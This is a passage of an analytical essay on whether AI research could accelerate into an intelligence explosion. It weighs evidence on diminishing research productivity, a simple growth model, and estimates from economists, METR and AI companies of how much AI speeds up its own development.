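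Machines solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems, but people had solved none of them. It isn't clear how impressive the two solutions are, because some of Erdős's problems have defeated strong mathematicians for decades and others have had little attention. The 66 failures don't show that there is a barrier, just as unsolved problems couldn't settle the disagreement between McGinn and Deutsch.

OpenAI has claimed many more results and released the manuscripts. Other mathematicians need to check these before we can count them, because a long argument can look convincing and still contain a false step. A computer can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If a machine writes proofs faster than people can read them, mathematicians may be left with a growing backlog of unchecked proofs.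 That would slow the use of its results even if the machine kept improving.

### The tasks we can score

Progress did not stop in any of these cases when machines reached human level. In chess and Go it continued for years, and in the others machines reached that level too recently to know whether it will last. This is decent evidence against a general barrier at the human level, but these tasks are not a random sample of the tasks that require thinking.

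Margondai and colleagues observe that machines have mostly passed experts on tasks that are narrow, clearly specified and easy to score. One reason is that scores are useful for training. KataGo could play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Developers of forecasting systems can test changes on old questions, with the outcomes hidden, to see which would have helped. We also rely on scores to know that a machine has passed people. If a machine became better than any historian at judging what caused the First World War, historians would probably still disagree about whether it had, because no score could settle the question.

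Judging a new theory can take decades, far longer than scoring a game, a debate or an Olympiad problem. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when surveys of the ocean floor supported it. A developer training a machine to found theories might wait fifty years for a single reliable score, and many good ideas would score poorly in the meantime. Machines may prove as good at founding theories as they are at chess, perhaps because skills learned on quick tasks carry over to slow ones, but we can't tell from their record on quick tasks.

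## Whether research effort yields less as knowledge grows

Good's argument depends on how well machines do the research that produces better machines. Economists who have measured what research achieves in other fields have mostly found that each advance takes more work than the last.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat economic growth as the product of two numbers:

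$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If growth stays at 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A company that spends $100 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if much of the money goes on equipment.

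"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found falling research productivity in many industries and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took over 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to keep growth steady.

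The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. *Should-Read*, a brief Equitable Growth comment on an early version of the paper, questions that choice. In percentage terms, going from 3,500 transistors to 7,000 is the same progress as going from 57 billion to 114 billion. Yet even if the later doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them adds nearly a million times as many transistors. Percentages suit economists because they usually describe living standards that way, but Chalmers's argument had the same difficulty with scales.

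Research productivity can fall even if ideas aren't getting harder to find. If two teams duplicate each other's work, doubling the number of researchers will less than double the discoveries. Some discoveries, such as a drug that lengthens lives, may also add little to measured output. Progress can continue while research productivity falls. Chips kept improving for over 40 years because the industry kept adding researchers.

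### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad applies these findings to AI. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it: the first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad expects AI research to become less productive too, even if machines do it, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a slight decline in productivity would become large after many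 rounds of self-improvement.

He also uses the chip figures against Bostrom, who suggested that recalcitrance might fall as machines became more intelligent. Bostrom imagined a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and thought this was roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. But the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. For chess and Go, this again depends on the scale. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially by that measure.

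Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion are making an extraordinary claim and haven't supplied the evidence for it. He does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible. He also explains that diminishing research productivity means a *fixed* amount of research achieves less as knowledge grows. The main reply starts from this point. If AI systems do the research, better systems also increase the amount of research.

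### A simple growth model

Let *A* be the capability of AI and *S* the amount of research going into it. A common way to write the growth rate of *A* is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,S^{a}A^{-b}$$

Here *k* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and *b* measures how much harder each advance becomes. If *S* is fixed and *b* is above zero, growth slows down, as Thorstad says. But if AI does the research and *S* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power *a* − *b*. Growth then speeds up if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller.

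If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If *b* is 1.5 instead, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last.

| Doubling | Time if *b* = 0.5 | Time if *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 8.5 months | 1.4 years |
| Third | 6 months | 2 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 4 years |
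| Tenth | 16 days | 23 years |
| All ten | 3.3 years | 75 years |

Research productivity falls in both columns, by 29% with each doubling of *A* in the first and by 65% in the second. In the first column, *A* still grows by a larger percentage each year, because the amount of research grows faster than its productivity falls. Diminishing returns therefore don't by themselves prevent an explosion. In the second column, *A* grows like *t*², as in one of the earlier examples of rising recalcitrance, so the amount it gains each year rises but its percentage growth falls.

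The first column can't be taken literally for long, because its doublings get shorter so quickly that *A* would become infinite after 3.4 years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement and the faster research it makes possible. If each doubling requires a new model that takes three months to train, no doubling can take just 16 days. The value of *b* could also rise as the easier improvements run out. Thorstad points out that a 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

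We can estimate the ratio *a*/*b* from history. If progress is steady, additional research is only offsetting the growing difficulty, so *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *S*. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives a ratio of about 5. Moore's law is the standard example of falling research productivity, but this ratio is well above 1, so progress would have sped up if every doubling in chip density had also doubled research effort. For the whole American economy, with income growing at 2% a year and research effort doubling every 13 years, the ratio is only about 0.4.

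### Estimates for AI research

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation studying the transition to advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns to research effort in AI software, centred on about 1.2. At the central value, software alone could drive an acceleration, but the range extends well below 1, where it could not.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate a ratio of about 1. They measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By one estimate, the computing power needed falls to a third each year. AI companies' staff and computing power have also roughly tripled each year, so progress and effort have grown at about the same rate. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, ranging from 1.5-fold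 a year, for small models, to tenfold. With the same growth in effort, these estimates would give ratios from 0.4 to 2.1.

A ratio above 1 is enough only if research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, as the simple model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues try to check this link with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling efficiency should raise a model's score by about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself with a ratio of 1, that gain would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

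They estimate that each point has recently added at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

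Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. But the threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year and their other figures are right, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. They also expect the gain per point to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

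### Whether experiments set the pace

AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used only 10%. If a company can run 100 experiments a week, a thousand more AI researchers might choose better experiments, but they couldn't run more of them. Thorstad makes a similar point about algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps became instantaneous and the rest couldn't speed up, the algorithm would be only ten times as fast.

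The dispute is about how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

An input's share of spending is a rough guide to its weight. If a company spends its money efficiently, a 1% increase in any input should raise total research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. According to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a third is the right weight for thinking, making every researcher four times as productive would multiply total effort by only about 1.6, the cube root of 4. The gain per point would then be about 3%, a fifth of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. However, this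 weight comes from a time when people did nearly all the thinking, and it could change a great deal as AI takes over that work.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Some recent improvements help large models much more than small ones, so an AI that invented many of them might have to wait for more chips to benefit. But developers may have found these improvements because they were building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that don't require more computing power.

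A company whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips, which adds another feedback loop. This one is slower, because it depends on factories and power stations.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, expects automated researchers to overcome these limits. The economist Noah Smith quotes him in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has improved very quickly because developers can check answers and train models on thousands of attempts. He estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week. However, a computer can check a formal proof quickly but may need weeks to find out whether a new training method works on a large model, which weakens the comparison with mathematics.

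### Evidence from inside the AI companies

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop is still 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. This shortfall is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, but similar to the fivefold gap that results from giving thinking a weight of a third.

Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. From January to July 2026, OpenAI's models could complete tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. The July limit was about the same as the average for the period. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks with the same 80% reliability. The later OpenAI figures described above weaken Naam's argument, because the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but they don't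 remove the gap between benchmarks and real research.

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research Claude does. The share that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on over 90% of the work but completed none of it alone. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company said in September that it had not seen a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

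METR reached a larger estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI had caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

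The new figure is higher partly because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, puts a previous estimate without the newest internal models at about 1.7. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't fully check it. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and METR estimated progress only on well-specified tasks. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make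 METR's work harder to check. He said they protect commercial secrets and avoid giving others "a road map". METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025, AI tools slowed the programmers down, although they believed the tools had helped.

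Even if the staff are right, individuals working 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company 12-fold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was writing more code, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. The two figures also cover different periods, since the 12-fold estimate is for the newest model and the 1.9 is an average over about a year.

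To sustain the acceleration, each new gain in capability would have to increase research effort by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further advances. A doubled rate of progress doesn't show that this condition holds. If AI tools tripled research effort and then stopped improving, progress would jump, then slow again as further advances became harder. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model to AI's progress and research spending, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the simple growth model, that would make *b* greater than zero, but it doesn't establish whether *b* is greater than *a*.

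Better data would help settle this question. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

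### Progress in only some abilities

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the first kind. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and training other models, but slowly at work that is harder to check.

Even within AI research, some improvements have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Or suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would double, and progress would then stop until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely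 to come in spurts. A narrow AI system might still discover something that removes the limit, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.
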